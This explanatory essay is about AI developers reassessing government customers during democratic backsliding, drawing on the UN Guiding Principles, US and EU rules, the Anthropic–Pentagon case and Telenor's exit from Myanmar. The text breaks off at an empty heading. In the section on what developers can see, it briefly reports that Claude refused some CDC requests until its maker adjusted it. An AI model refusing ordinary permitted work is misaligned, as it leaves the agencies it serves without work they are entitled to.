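# How AI developers should reassess government customers when democracy declines

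## The problem of a government customer that changes

Governments buy artificial intelligence from private companies under contracts that run for years. A government that held fair elections and obeyed independent courts when it signed may do neither by the time the contract comes up for renewal. The AI developer then has to work out what has changed, whether its product plays any part in the change, and what the contract and its own standards allow it to do.

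In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a language model to the interior ministry of a democracy, which wants it to translate and sort asylum papers, letters from foreign police forces and a records office's backlog. The developer checks the ministry, finds nothing alarming and signs. Three years later, the software, the contract and, on paper, the customer are the same. But the governing party has packed the courts with loyalists, and a new unit in the ministry uses the model to sort articles, tip-offs and private letters into files on journalists.

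### Country, agency and use

In that story, the country got worse when the party took over the courts, the agency got worse when the ministry set up a unit to watch the press, and the use of the product got worse when it shifted from sorting asylum papers to sorting files on journalists. These changes can happen separately. In a declining democracy, the weather service still produces forecasts and hospitals still need letters translated. A police force can also abuse people in a country whose courts and elections work well. It therefore matters which agency or unit operates the product (the end user). This may not be the body that signed the contract.

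A country's democratic decline makes the news and shows up in yearly ratings. An agency's conduct comes to light more slowly, through court judgments, inspectors and campaign groups, and misuse of one product may leave no trace outside the customer's own logs. The evidence that is easiest for a developer to get is therefore the least useful for knowing how the customer is using its model.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, draws much the same distinction in its advice to companies that sell surveillance technology to governments, foreign or domestic. EFF wants a company to refuse a sale if the product will go into a system that will foreseeably serve abuses, if that part of the government has a record of abuse with similar technology, or if the government's overall record raises "credible concerns" about the sale. A bad overall record matters because of what it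 suggests about how the product will be used. The advice excludes general-purpose technology unless the company has clear reason to expect its use in surveillance. The invented developer falls outside the advice in its first year and inside it by the third, and nothing on the developer's own side shows when that changed.

### How backsliding differs from a coup

Democratic backsliding happens when the people who govern weaken elections, courts, the press or other checks on their power. Political scientists disagree about whether it includes coups. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, counted them as a form of it. Haggard and Kaufman, in *Backsliding*, limit the term to gradual erosion by elected governments and exclude coups, including the "self-coup", in which an elected leader suddenly seizes extra power. The narrower sense is more useful to a supplier because gradual erosion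 and coups look so different from outside.

In a coup, soldiers or other insiders illegally remove the head of government, so the supplier's customer changes on a known date. Backsliding usually has no such date. In the form Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, elected leaders stay in office and weaken the checks on their power one at a time, by referendum, statute and parliamentary vote. Her main example is Turkey. Constitutional changes that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan carried by referendum in 2010 let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the board that disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Another law let the national intelligence agency collect data from "any entity in Turkey" without a judge's permission.

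Some government contracts contain an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the customer use the product for anything its own law permits. Under such a clause, a statute like the Turkish one expands what the customer may do without any change to the contract.

Even attentive outsiders struggle to recognise democratic decline early. As Bermeo points out, established democracies also rewrite their election and media laws, so it is hard to prove a hostile purpose from any single change. Haggard and Kaufman argue that small, legally ambiguous steps disorient the public, which often recognises what is happening only when it is too late to respond. A developer's sales team in another country has a free press at home, but probably few other advantages over that public in recognising the decline.

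This situation is not rare. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), published yearly by the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates countries' political institutions, listed 44 countries as moving towards autocracy. They include seven members of the European Union, as well as the United Kingdom and the United States. Democracy Without Borders noted that 28 of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and that 15 of those have since become autocracies. Because the United States is on the list, the biggest American developers face this problem with their own government as well as with customers abroad.

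### Why a check at signing goes stale

Companies that want to avoid dangerous customers usually begin with a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which establishes who a customer is, who controls it and what it wants the product for. The practice is most familiar from banking. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the Caribbean regional text of the international standard against money laundering, requires banks to learn who owns and controls a customer and what the business relationship is for. It also requires ongoing due diligence, which means that throughout the relationship the bank must compare the customer's transactions with what it knows about the customer and ask questions when they stop matching.

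Without that second part, the check covers only the day it was done. In the invented case, all the developer's answers were true at signing, but three years later all are out of date. A different unit operates the model, the minister no longer faces an independent court, and the purpose has changed. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main international standard for company conduct, treat due diligence as ongoing for a similar reason.

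EFF brought the banking idea to technology sales in 2011. Cohn, Timm and York (2012) set it out at length in EFF's *Human Rights and Technology Sales*, which called for "ongoing evaluation" of whether a government was using a product for abuses, led by a named person with real authority. EFF's current list of things to review covers what the customer's staff write in technical specifications and support requests, what the country's interception laws allow, and what credible journalists and rights groups report. Support requests may be the most underrated of these. If the invented ministry's new unit asked the help desk how to match one author's name across several spellings, the developer would learn more from that request than from news reports.

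The US State Department moved the same way with guidance issued in September 2020. Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters* (2020) explains that the guidance is meant to help companies spot the risk that a foreign government will misuse a product with surveillance capabilities, especially when the sale needs no export licence. The U.S. Department of State's *Draft U.S. Government Guidance for the Export of Hardware, Software and Technology* (2019) had covered "intended and unintended surveillance capabilities", a phrase broad enough to include a translation model. The final guidance concerns foreign governments, so it doesn't help an American developer selling to an American agency.

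Government purchasing practices can make it harder for developers to reassess their government customers. The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, launched a shared platform called USAi in August 2025. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, one agreement with USAi gives an agency several developers' models and replaces separate contracts, security reviews and compliance checks for each vendor. The government used those processes to check its suppliers, but they were also occasions when suppliers met the people who would use their products.

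### What the developer can see, and whether it can switch the service off

A bank can do ongoing due diligence because it processes its customers' payments. Whether an AI developer can do the same depends on how the government accesses the model.

| Route | Who runs the model | What the developer can see | Can the developer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own interface | The developer | The requests themselves, within the limits of its privacy terms | Yes, by blocking requests or closing the account |
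| A cloud reseller | The reseller | What the reseller agrees to pass on, perhaps only totals | Indirectly, through the reseller or by withdrawing the model from it |
| A contractor's product | The contractor, or the developer on the contractor's account | Usually the contractor's traffic, often without knowing which agency lies behind it | Only by cutting off the contractor, which may hit its other customers too |
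| A classified or on-premises installation | The government or its contractor | Little or nothing, unless the contract provides for it | Usually not |
| Downloadable weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) | Anyone with a copy | Nothing | No; a licence can forbid a use, but the copy keeps running |

The fullest public record of these differences comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. The facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) are largely undisputed. Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect, in real time, activity the company considers harmful, and can sometimes intervene. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using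 that version, and Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, reaches the department through partner platforms, and contractors also build Claude into their own products. A monitoring tool on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the department's prompts. Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. That leaves the acceptable use policy, Anthropic's list of forbidden uses, which the court called "a purely contractual limit". If the customer broke the policy, Anthropic would find out only from someone else.

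How much a developer can see of its models' classified use seems to depend partly on what it negotiates. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud, under safety systems that OpenAI controls, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. OpenAI argues that this makes its limits easier to enforce than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's. Outsiders cannot verify this account because the deployment is secret.

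An intermediary's ability to cut off an agency's access to a model can matter more than the developer's. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, the General Services Administration suspended all of the company's models on its USAi platform at once. An operator that can remove a model from every agency on its platform could presumably remove it from one, so a developer that wants to cut off a single agency may have to persuade the operator to do it.

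Even a developer that sees every request may not recognise when a government is misusing its model. Cohn and colleagues observed that surveillance and filtering tools often serve both legitimate and illegitimate purposes, and this is even more true of language models. A request to translate a newspaper article and file it under its author's name looks the same whether a press office or a secret police unit sends it. A pattern emerges over thousands of requests, but the developer may not keep records long enough to see it. According to Privacy International, OpenAI keeps business customers' data for up to 30 days, and only to meet legal obligations or resolve reports.

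### Accomplices and unelected executives

One worry is that suppliers become accomplices to repression. Cohn and colleagues borrowed the phrase "repression's little helper" for companies that equipped authoritarian governments. In Bahrain, which had reportedly bought its monitoring technology from the German company Trovicor, interrogators showed activists transcripts of their own messages and calls, and dozens were tortured. Netsweeper, a Canadian company whose filters blocked political websites in Yemen and the Gulf, refused to discuss the matter. Both companies, however, supplied governments that were already authoritarian. These cases show that interrogators use imported technology, but they are much weaker evidence of how often elected governments turn it on their critics.

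The evidence on that point is closer to testimony. *When the Guardrails Come Off* (Ryan, 2026) draws on three decades of work in fragile and post-conflict countries, where Ryan watched surveillance powers that governments had justified by terrorism drift towards political monitoring. It also cites a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could give a government "a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government". Older surveillance needed clerks to read what it collected, and they were expensive and sometimes disclosed what they read. The hypothetical ministry already had an AI system that could do this reading, and only had to give it new files.

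The opposite worry is that unelected companies overrule governments. After Anthropic refused to lift its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Days earlier, in a meeting with the company, he had called its concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto. His objection would therefore apply even if the supplier were right about the danger. Garrett Langley, who runs the surveillance company Flock, makes a similar argument about his own customers. Cox (2025), in *How Surveillance Firms Use ‘Democracy’ As a Cover for Serving ICE*, quotes him as relying on elected representatives to settle "what is and is not acceptable".

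The argument against letting companies judge governments has considerable force. Voters can remove a minister but not a chief executive. A company may misread a foreign country's politics, or present its commercial interest as principle. Backsliding governments also often have public support. In Ecuador, by Bermeo's account, 82 percent of voters backed Rafael Correa's plan for the assembly that went on to rewrite the constitution and shut out the sitting Congress. A foreign supplier that withdrew over that vote would have had to explain why it opposed a decision most voters supported. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and presented Anthropic's refusal as covering a narrow set of uses.

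But Langley's position depends on a working democratic process, which backsliding undermines. A party that has packed the courts still passes laws, but the journalists in the ministry's files have no independent court in which to contest them. Someone then has to judge whether the process has stopped working. If the supplier does, Hegseth's complaint applies in full, and the supplier will look even more political if it makes that judgment during a dispute.

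The disagreement is sharper when a developer can switch its model off. The Department of War had justified its measures against Anthropic partly by citing a fear that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. It backed away from that argument once it was clear, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, that Anthropic had no such access. A developer able to switch off its model could have stopped the invented ministry, but that ability would also have given an honest ministry reason to hesitate before buying.

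## What international standards ask of a supplier after the contract is signed

Hegseth and Langley both objected to suppliers passing judgment on elected governments. The UN Guiding Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, call for a narrower judgment. Under them, a company works out how it is involved in harm to people and how much influence it has over whoever is doing the harm. It does not have to decide whether its customer's country is still a democracy. The Principles apply to companies of every size, and to their dealings with states as well as other businesses. They are not a treaty, and ignoring them is not in itself illegal.

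Suppose a developer sells a police force a language model for summarising case files and translating witness interviews. Two years later, the force sets up a public order unit. The unit uses the model to compile lists of anti-government protest organisers from intercepted messages, and officers arrest some of the people listed.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

Principle 13 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights distinguishes harm that a company causes, harm that it contributes to, and harm directly linked to its products through a business relationship. Principles 19 and 22 attach different duties to each. What a company should do also depends heavily on its leverage, which is its ability to change the conduct of the party causing the harm.

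| Involvement | In the police example | What the developer should do | Does it owe the victims a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | Through its own carelessness, the developer leaks the names of witnesses from its servers | Stop the harm | Yes |
| Contributing | Its engineers help the unit tune the model to pick out protest organisers | Stop helping, and use its leverage to reduce the harm that remains | Yes |
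| Direct link | The unit makes the lists on its own, with a model that the force bought for case files | Use its leverage, try to gain more, and consider leaving if that fails | No, though it may choose to help |

At first, the developer is probably only directly linked to the arrests, because police officers choose the targets and carry them out. That may change, because the United Nations commentary counts omissions as well as actions among a company's activities. If a defence lawyer sends the developer one of the lists and the developer renews the contract without acting on it, the lawyer can reasonably argue that the developer now contributes to the arrests. The commentary does not specify when a direct link becomes a contribution. A review therefore has to cover the developer's own conduct since the last review as well as the customer's.

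Knowledge matters in criminal law too. The commentary reads international cases as defining aiding a crime as knowingly giving practical help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on it. A developer still has a reason to look closely at what the police are doing, even if this definition might tempt it not to. According to the commentary, due diligence can help a company against legal claims by showing that it took every reasonable step to stay out of the abuse, though this does not guarantee protection.

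### When to look again

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and reports harm to people's rights connected with its business. The United Nations commentary on Principle 18 lists the occasions for a fresh assessment:

- before a new activity or relationship
- before a major decision or change in the operation
- in response to, or in anticipation of, changes in the surroundings, such as rising social tensions
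- periodically, for as long as the relationship lasts

In the police example, the developer would reassess before selling the force more accounts or a new feature, and again if parliament relaxed the rules on intercepting messages. The words "in anticipation" mean the developer does not have to wait for the first arrest. The commentary does not specify how often "periodically" means.

An assessment should include consulting the people at risk, in this case protest organisers and the lawyers who defend them. If the developer cannot reach them safely, it can consult independent experts, including human rights defenders. Principle 19 also requires the developer to give responsibility to people at the right level and to provide a budget for acting on what they find. A developer does not meet this requirement if the analyst who discovers the lists has no say over the renewal.

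Under Principle 17, some customers require deeper due diligence than others, depending on the risk of severe harm and the setting. In conflict areas and similar places, where security forces may commit gross abuses, the commentary on Principle 23 tells companies to treat the risk of complicity as a matter of legal compliance and to consult credible outsiders. This deeper and more frequent review is usually called heightened due diligence. The commentary gives conflict areas only as an example of a dangerous setting, so a police force that can detain people in a country where judges have lost their independence seems to qualify too, even in peacetime.

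### Leverage, and when to leave

The developer's leverage over the police depends largely on whether it can switch the model off. If it cannot, it may have little to bargain with except updates, support and contract renewal.

A company that lacks leverage should try to gain more. The United Nations commentary suggests offering the other party incentives or help in building its capacity, or working with others. The developer could offer a lower price if the force has a judge approve each search of intercepted messages. It could also approach the force together with the cloud company that hosts the model, or with the force's other suppliers. Capacity-building needs care with a customer like this, because training officers to use the model better may simply improve the lists they produce.

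When a company is directly linked to a harm but did not cause or contribute to it, its next step depends on its leverage, how crucial the relationship is to it, how severe the abuse is, and whether leaving would itself harm people. If it has too little leverage and cannot get more, it should consider ending the relationship, after credibly assessing the harm that leaving would do. For example, a police force may use a model both in its public order unit and to translate emergency calls from people who speak minority languages. Cutting off only the public order unit would then do less damage than cutting off the whole force, if the developer can separate them. Ending a relationship in a way that limits such damage is called responsible exit. Telenor's departure from Myanmar shows how badly an exit can go.

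The commentary calls a relationship "crucial" if it provides something essential to the company's business that the company cannot reasonably get elsewhere. This definition fits a factory's only source of a metal much better than it fits a customer such as a police force, which provides money that other customers can also provide. A developer that depends on one government for most of its income would no doubt call that relationship crucial, but the definition gives little support for doing so. Even a crucial relationship does not excuse a company from acting. It makes leaving harder, and the commentary then considers how severe the harm is.

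Under the commentary, severity depends on the scale and scope of the harm and whether it can be put right. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the developer needs to see change before deciding whether to leave. It has some time to negotiate if officers question the people on the lists for an hour and release them, but very little if officers hold them for months in a prison known for torture. While it stays, the developer should be able to show what it is doing to reduce the harm, and it must accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences of the connection.

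### Following up

If the force agrees to seek a judge's approval before each search, Principle 20 says the developer should check whether the change is working, using figures and feedback from those affected. The developer might compare the number of searches with the number of approvals, and ask defence lawyers whether arrests have stopped. If the force refuses to share either figure, the developer has reason to doubt that it is keeping the agreement.

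Principle 21 calls for companies whose work risks severe harm to report formally and publicly, without endangering people or breaching legitimate commercial confidentiality. Police contracts often contain secrecy terms, so the developer has a reason to negotiate an exception for this reporting before it signs.

If the developer contributed to the arrests, Principle 22 says it should also help remedy the harm through "legitimate processes". It could pay compensation, or give a court the records of how its engineers helped the unit. Backsliding makes this harder, because the courts that would hear the claim may no longer be independent. The United Nations commentary mentions alternatives, including a company's own complaints channel and the National Contact Points. The contact points are government offices that handle complaints under the guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies.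 A protest organiser could complain to the contact point in the developer's home country, which can mediate but cannot order the developer to do anything.

### Guidance for technology companies

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations that, as Ropes & Gray note, follow the UN Guiding Principles. The OECD's accompanying 2018 due diligence guidance describes a repeating cycle in which a company tracks the results of its measures and uses them in its next assessment.

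The UN human rights office (OHCHR)'s B-Tech project applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. Its paper *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) presents the Principles as especially useful to companies that "will have to regularly review" risks from the use of their products. A companion paper, *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), covers how to address those risks.

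The US State Department's September 2020 guidance is more practical than any of these for sellers of surveillance-capable products. According to Ropes & Gray's summary, its section on the period after a sale advises companies to reassess a foreign government customer before renewing a licence, before providing new services, after major changes in the business relationship, and after social or political changes in the customer's country that could lead to misuse. The last of these comes closer than anything in the Guiding Principles to treating democratic backsliding as a trigger, an event fixed in advance that sets off a review. The department also advised sellers to follow news from the customer's country and keep in touch with civil society groups there.

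The guidance includes a long list of red flags. Many concern the country, such as a lack of independent courts, vague or secret surveillance laws, government access to technology companies' data without proper safeguards, and the arbitrary detention of journalists or members of minorities. Others concern the agency, which may have misused similar products before or work closely with a security service that has. A few concern the sale itself, such as signs that others besides the named end user will use the product. The seller weighs each flag together with the others and the circumstances, and no single flag is meant to end a sale.

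The list would have covered much of what Bermeo described in Turkey. The laws on judicial discipline and on the intelligence agency's data collection closely match two of the flags. Both were in published statutes, so a supplier could have found them without access to the customer's logs.

The department was also more willing than the United Nations to have companies act before they were sure. It said that after a credible and significant complaint, the seller should disable the product remotely, or limit upgrades and support, until it has finished investigating. The defence lawyer's letter might be enough to pause the public order unit's access. To make this possible, the department advised sellers to prefer cloud access to installation on the customer's premises and to use licence keys that expire. It also advised each seller to reserve a right to end the contract "in its sole discretion"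 if it finds evidence of misuse, a term few governments will readily accept.

The US State Department (2020) called the guidance "voluntary", so its influence depends on the officials and information behind it, and both have shrunk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy* (2026), the department has closed most offices of the human rights bureau that produced the guidance. The guidance refers companies to the department's yearly country reports on human rights. Since August 2025, those reports have omitted fair trials, privacy, elections and freedom of assembly, which a supplier would most need to follow in a backsliding country. The next set was due in February 2026 and had not appeared by the start of July. A company following the guidance now has to find most of its evidence elsewhere.

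*AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'* (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026) reports that draft US General Services Administration rules for civilian AI contracts would require suppliers to grant an "irrevocable" licence "for any lawful Government purpose". An American developer that followed the 2020 advice abroad would therefore reserve the right to revoke foreign governments' licences, while its own government wants it to give up that right at home.

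### What EU law requires

The standards described so far are voluntary. Two European Union laws come close to making some of what they ask compulsory, but neither does much about the police force.

The first is Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. It has special rules for cyber-surveillance items, which are products specially designed to watch people covertly by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. If an exporter learns through its own due diligence that the buyer intends to use such an item for internal repression or serious human rights violations, and the item does not already need a licence, the exporter must tell the national authority, which decides whether to require one. The EU's guidelines call on exporters to check whether a product meets the definition, examine whether its capabilities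 lend themselves to repression, and watch for red flags (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Video cameras are outside the definition because they do not collect data from information and telecommunication systems.

A general-purpose language model probably falls outside it too, since such models are not specially designed for covert surveillance. A version built to sort intercepted messages could well fall within it. Even then, the duty applies only to exports, so a change of government two years after delivery does not trigger it, although a later delivery might. A sale from one EU country to the police of another is not an export from the Union, so the duty does not cover it. This gap includes sales to the several EU members on V-Dem's list of declining countries.

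The second law, the European Union's due diligence directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/1760*, 2026), turns parts of the Guiding Principles into legal duties for very large companies. Earlier this year lawmakers cut it back through the Omnibus I package. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with turnover above €1.5 billion inside the Union. The largest technology companies meet that test, but smaller AI developers do not. EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026) reports that governments must apply the amended rules from 26 July 2029, with a separate timetable for the annual statement that companies have to publish.

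The limit on which activities the directive covers is a bigger problem than company size. The directive applies to a company's "chain of activities", which on the customer's side includes only the distribution, transport and storage of a product on the company's behalf. A police force that uses a model does none of these things, so its conduct falls outside the directive, however much the developer knows about it. The chain also excludes the distribution of export-controlled products once the authorities have approved the export. A lawyer for the arrested organisers might argue that a developer running the model on its own servers is harming them through its "own operations", which the directive does cover, but a court could easily decide that the police caused the harm.

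This gap was a political choice. The European Commission's original proposal covered the full value chain, and BHRRC's *Will the EU turn a blind eye to human rights impacts* describes pushback from some member states during the negotiations. BHRRC also published a call from campaigners for the law to cover the sale, deployment and use of technology by others.

The original European Union directive required a company, as a last resort, to end a business relationship if it had no reasonable prospect of preventing the harm. The Omnibus I amendments removed that duty, as Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) explains. In that situation, the company must now take on no new business with the partner and draw up a stronger plan if one has a reasonable chance of working. It must also suspend the activities concerned if the law governing the contract entitles it to, after considering whether suspension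 would cause manifestly worse harm than the abuse. Member states must make suspension possible in contracts under their own law, except where the law obliges the parties to enter the contract.

The amendments cut routine monitoring from once a year to once every five years and lower the maximum fine from at least 5% of worldwide turnover to 3%, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026). The longer interval is less worrying than it looks, because a company must still reassess without undue delay after a significant change or when it has reason to think new risks have arisen. But the directive does not require a business partner to disclose classified information or information whose disclosure would endanger a state's essential security interests. Even if a future amendment extended the directive to the police force, the force could use that exception to withhold the records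 that matter most.

National parliaments cannot add general due diligence duties that diverge from the directive's core articles, but they can set stricter rules for specific products, services or situations. This might allow a national law on AI sold to police forces.

### Are the standards too vague?

Critics can point to a lot of soft language in the Guiding Principles. They do not specify the line between contributing to harm and merely being linked to it, or how quickly a company must see change. Even when a company has no leverage left, it need only "consider" leaving. Two honest developers could reach opposite decisions about the same police force, and a dishonest one could keep supplying it for years while claiming to be building leverage.

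The Principles still rule out some decisions, and quite a few suppliers would fail to meet even these limits. The developer cannot sign the contract, run no further checks and later defend itself by saying that conditions were acceptable when it signed. It cannot let its engineers keep helping the public order unit once it knows what the unit does. If it stays, it must be able to show what it is doing about the arrests.

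More precise rules also have drawbacks. The EU directive has exact thresholds and definitions, and its exact definition of a chain of activities excludes the police force. A developer that wants both coverage and precision can set its own triggers and deadlines in the contract. The objection remains strong in the hardest situation, when the force offers some reforms and nobody can tell whether they are genuine. The Principles list factors to weigh in that situation, but the developer still has to make the decision.

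### Why not follow national law alone?

Hegseth and Langley argue that elected governments should decide, which implies that a supplier should allow whatever the law allows. The "all lawful uses" clause at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon rests on this principle. Allison-Hope and Levine, two consultants on business and human rights, say the principle seems reasonable at first but reject it for three reasons. National law can fall short of international human rights standards. A government can signal that it does not intend to obey its own laws. And a company that accepts the principle in the United States will find it harder to resist the same demand from worse governments.

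The first two reasons matter most for a backsliding customer, and they tend to apply at different stages. A government that still controls parliament and cares about appearances changes the law, as Turkey's did. Later it may stop bothering to change the law. The third reason is a prediction about bargaining, and the paper cites no case of a company that lost an argument abroad because it had given way at home.

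Under Principle 23 of the Guiding Principles, companies should comply with all applicable laws and, where these conflict with human rights, honour the rights as far as they can. Usually there is no conflict, because the law seldom obliges a developer to sell to the police or renew a contract. A conflict would arise if the government ordered the developer to keep supplying the police. The developer would then have to do what it lawfully could to honour human rights and be able to show its efforts.

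A company and a government may interpret human rights law differently in a dispute over surveillance, but most governments have ratified the main human rights treaties. A developer that objects to arrests for peaceful protest is holding the police to commitments their own state has made, which makes it harder to accuse the company of imposing its private values. The State Department took a similar approach in 2020. According to Ropes & Gray, the department defined a legitimate law enforcement purpose by a government's commitments under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and urged American companies to check whether a foreign customer's laws were consistent with that declaration.

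## Telenor in Myanmar

Telenor, a telephone company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, followed much of the Guiding Principles before entering Myanmar and kept reassessing the country afterwards. But it never planned for the army's return to full power, and when that happened in 2021, Telenor had no safe way to leave.

Myanmar's government was Telenor's regulator, not its customer. It issued the licence, and it could order the company to block websites or hand over records about its 18 million subscribers. Those subscribers were at risk, just as the people named in an interior ministry's files are at risk from its AI system.

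### Entry during the opening

Myanmar's generals began to loosen their rule in 2011, and in 2013 Telenor was one of two foreign companies to win a telecoms licence. It had paid outside specialists to study human rights and corruption there. One of them, the consultancy BSR, found the country "on a positive trajectory" towards reform. Telenor (2025) told Norway's OECD contact point that before it bid, it had recognised the danger of lawful interception, which gives the authorities live access to calls, messages and phone locations. Telenor entered on the understanding that Myanmar would adopt safeguards such as court orders, and refused to activate interception without them. It also published yearly briefings on its human rights problems.

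The safeguards were never introduced. Telenor still bought, installed and tested the interception equipment and made it "ready for use", according to the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2025). In 2018 the European Union and Norway imposed sanctions on such equipment in Myanmar.

Telenor had other warnings. The army's ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya minority in 2017 showed that it was still willing to commit atrocities. Official requests for stored customer data rose from 9 in 2014 to 97 in 2020, and Telenor met 94 percent of the 2020 requests. In January 2021 another consultancy, Article One, reported to Telenor that the authorities' demands had grown more severe and more frequent over the past year. Telenor had commissioned that report, so it was examining the risks, but the contact point found that none of its assessments had considered what it would do under full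 military rule.

### Orders after the coup

At about two in the morning on 1 February 2021, soldiers forced their way into Telenor's data centres and, in Mandalay, ripped out cables. The junta shut down the country's networks that day. Within a week it also ordered operators to block Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. In its *Directive to block social media service* (2021), Telenor announced that it would comply with the Facebook order, although it thought the order neither necessary nor proportionate. Telenor published such orders until 14 February, when the regime made clear that further disclosure could endanger Telenor's staff.

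The junta also requested records of particular customers. Telenor received 153 such requests in 2021, and a single request could cover several people. Under the company's manual, staff were supposed to refer risky requests to senior managers. After the coup, Telenor complied with every request. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that about 1,300 customers were affected and that nearly 500 of them risked arrest. Telenor did not dispute these figures when the contact point asked for comment. *Myanmar-saken* (Andersrød, 2026) reported that the records included call logs, names, addresses and last known locations, but no conversations.

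One request concerned Aung Thu, an activist who had led protests against the coup. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative, which supports the customers now suing Telenor, the military asked for his data in September 2021, when he was in custody and about to be released. Telenor's Myanmar subsidiary referred the request to headquarters and then complied, although an internal assessment had found that doing so would infringe his human rights. In Claims Journal's *Telenor Sued Over Claims It Exposed Myanmar Customers to Junta Repression* (2026), Aung Thu says the authorities re-arrested him at the prison gate. He received another five-year sentence, and he says the data came up at his interrogation and trial.

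Telenor saw every request, including the phone numbers, unlike the developer of a model on a classified network. This did not protect its customers, because the people making the requests could imprison Telenor's staff.

The junta ordered every operator to activate interception. It set a deadline and stopped key foreign staff from leaving the country. Telenor still resisted, but it later acknowledged that it would probably have switched the equipment on if the military had threatened its employees.

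### The sale and the eventual owner

A steering committee at Telenor considered giving back the licence, abandoning the network or selling the business. It judged that the military would not take the licence back. Abandoning the network would have cut off subscribers and exposed local staff to prison or worse. Only a sale guaranteed that the foreign staff could go home. On 8 July 2021 Telenor announced that it was selling to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for 105 million dollars. Telenor says it made a large loss, and that its subsidiary's bank accounts held more cash than M1 paid.

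Telenor defended its choice of M1 partly by arguing that M1 would keep a fourth operator independent of the regime. By November 2021 that argument no longer held. The junta would approve the sale only if a local company took the majority, and the likely candidate was Shwe Byain Phyu Group, which had close ties to the military. *Telenor's Exit from Myanmar* (Tønnesson, 2022) describes the group as known mainly for trading petroleum. Regulators gave final approval on 18 March 2022, and the sale closed a week later.

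The contact point thought the junta's condition should have prompted Telenor to reassess the sale completely. Telenor instead ran an integrity check on Shwe Byain Phyu, concluded that the sale was still its only option and went ahead without speaking to the company. Telenor updated a human rights impact assessment that November, but the document covered abandonment and insolvency, two options it did not choose. As far as the contact point could establish, the contract with M1 imposed no human rights obligations. M1 said it hoped to continue Telenor's human rights work, but did not put this in writing.

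### What passed to the buyer

M1 bought the whole operating company, so the customer data and the interception equipment changed owners without being moved. SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military* describes the equipment as "active surveillance technology". Nobody disputes that the new owners received it, but Telenor insists that it never switched the equipment on, and the contact point noted that the software still needed updates that sanctions ruled out.

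Telenor's exit was itself dangerous. Under Telenor, the junta had to ask for records case by case, and a foreign company logged each request. In the contact point's view, the new majority owner would probably be inclined to help the authorities and had no interest in protecting customers. Subscribers could change their SIM cards, but that did not remove the records of whom they had already called.

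Telenor replies that the sale did not alter the risk to customers' privacy, because any owner would have had to obey the regime. This argument has some merit for stored records, but it is an awkward defence, since the risk was unchanged partly because Telenor was already meeting every request. The argument is weaker for interception, the one order Telenor had refused. A study that Telenor funded after the sale advised people in Myanmar to assume that interception was probably active on at least the four mobile networks. The sale may have hastened interception, but Telenor could not have refused indefinitely, and nobody can show what would have happened if it had stayed.

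### The complaint to the OECD contact point

SOMO, a Dutch research group that monitors multinational companies, complained to the Norwegian contact point in July 2021 on behalf of 474 civil society organisations in Myanmar. They accused Telenor of failing to examine how the sale would affect its customers and failing to consult the people at risk. The contact point accepted the complaint that September, six months before the sale closed. In December, the groups asked for an assurance that no user data would be transferred during the proceedings. Telenor asked to delay formal mediation until its staff were safe. Mediation began in June 2022, after the new owners had already received the data.

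In the talks, Telenor and the complainants agreed to study the risks to users and to explore a fund for people endangered by their digital records. The talks broke down in 2024 over the fund. The complainants wanted Telenor to contribute $180 million, or $10 for each former customer, to pay for measures such as secure communications and emergency grants. Telenor wanted the fund to pay only for raising awareness of digital risks.

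In December 2025 the contact point concluded that Telenor's due diligence had not matched the severity of the potential harm. It criticised the company for always putting its own employees first, for offering at-risk customers no help and for having no exit plan before the coup. It recommended that Telenor help to design and pay for the relief fund, but it has no power to order this. It did not decide whether Telenor's data had led to any particular arrest, but it thought the data could have been "part of a puzzle" that let the junta identify its opponents.

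### The lawsuit and the criminal investigation

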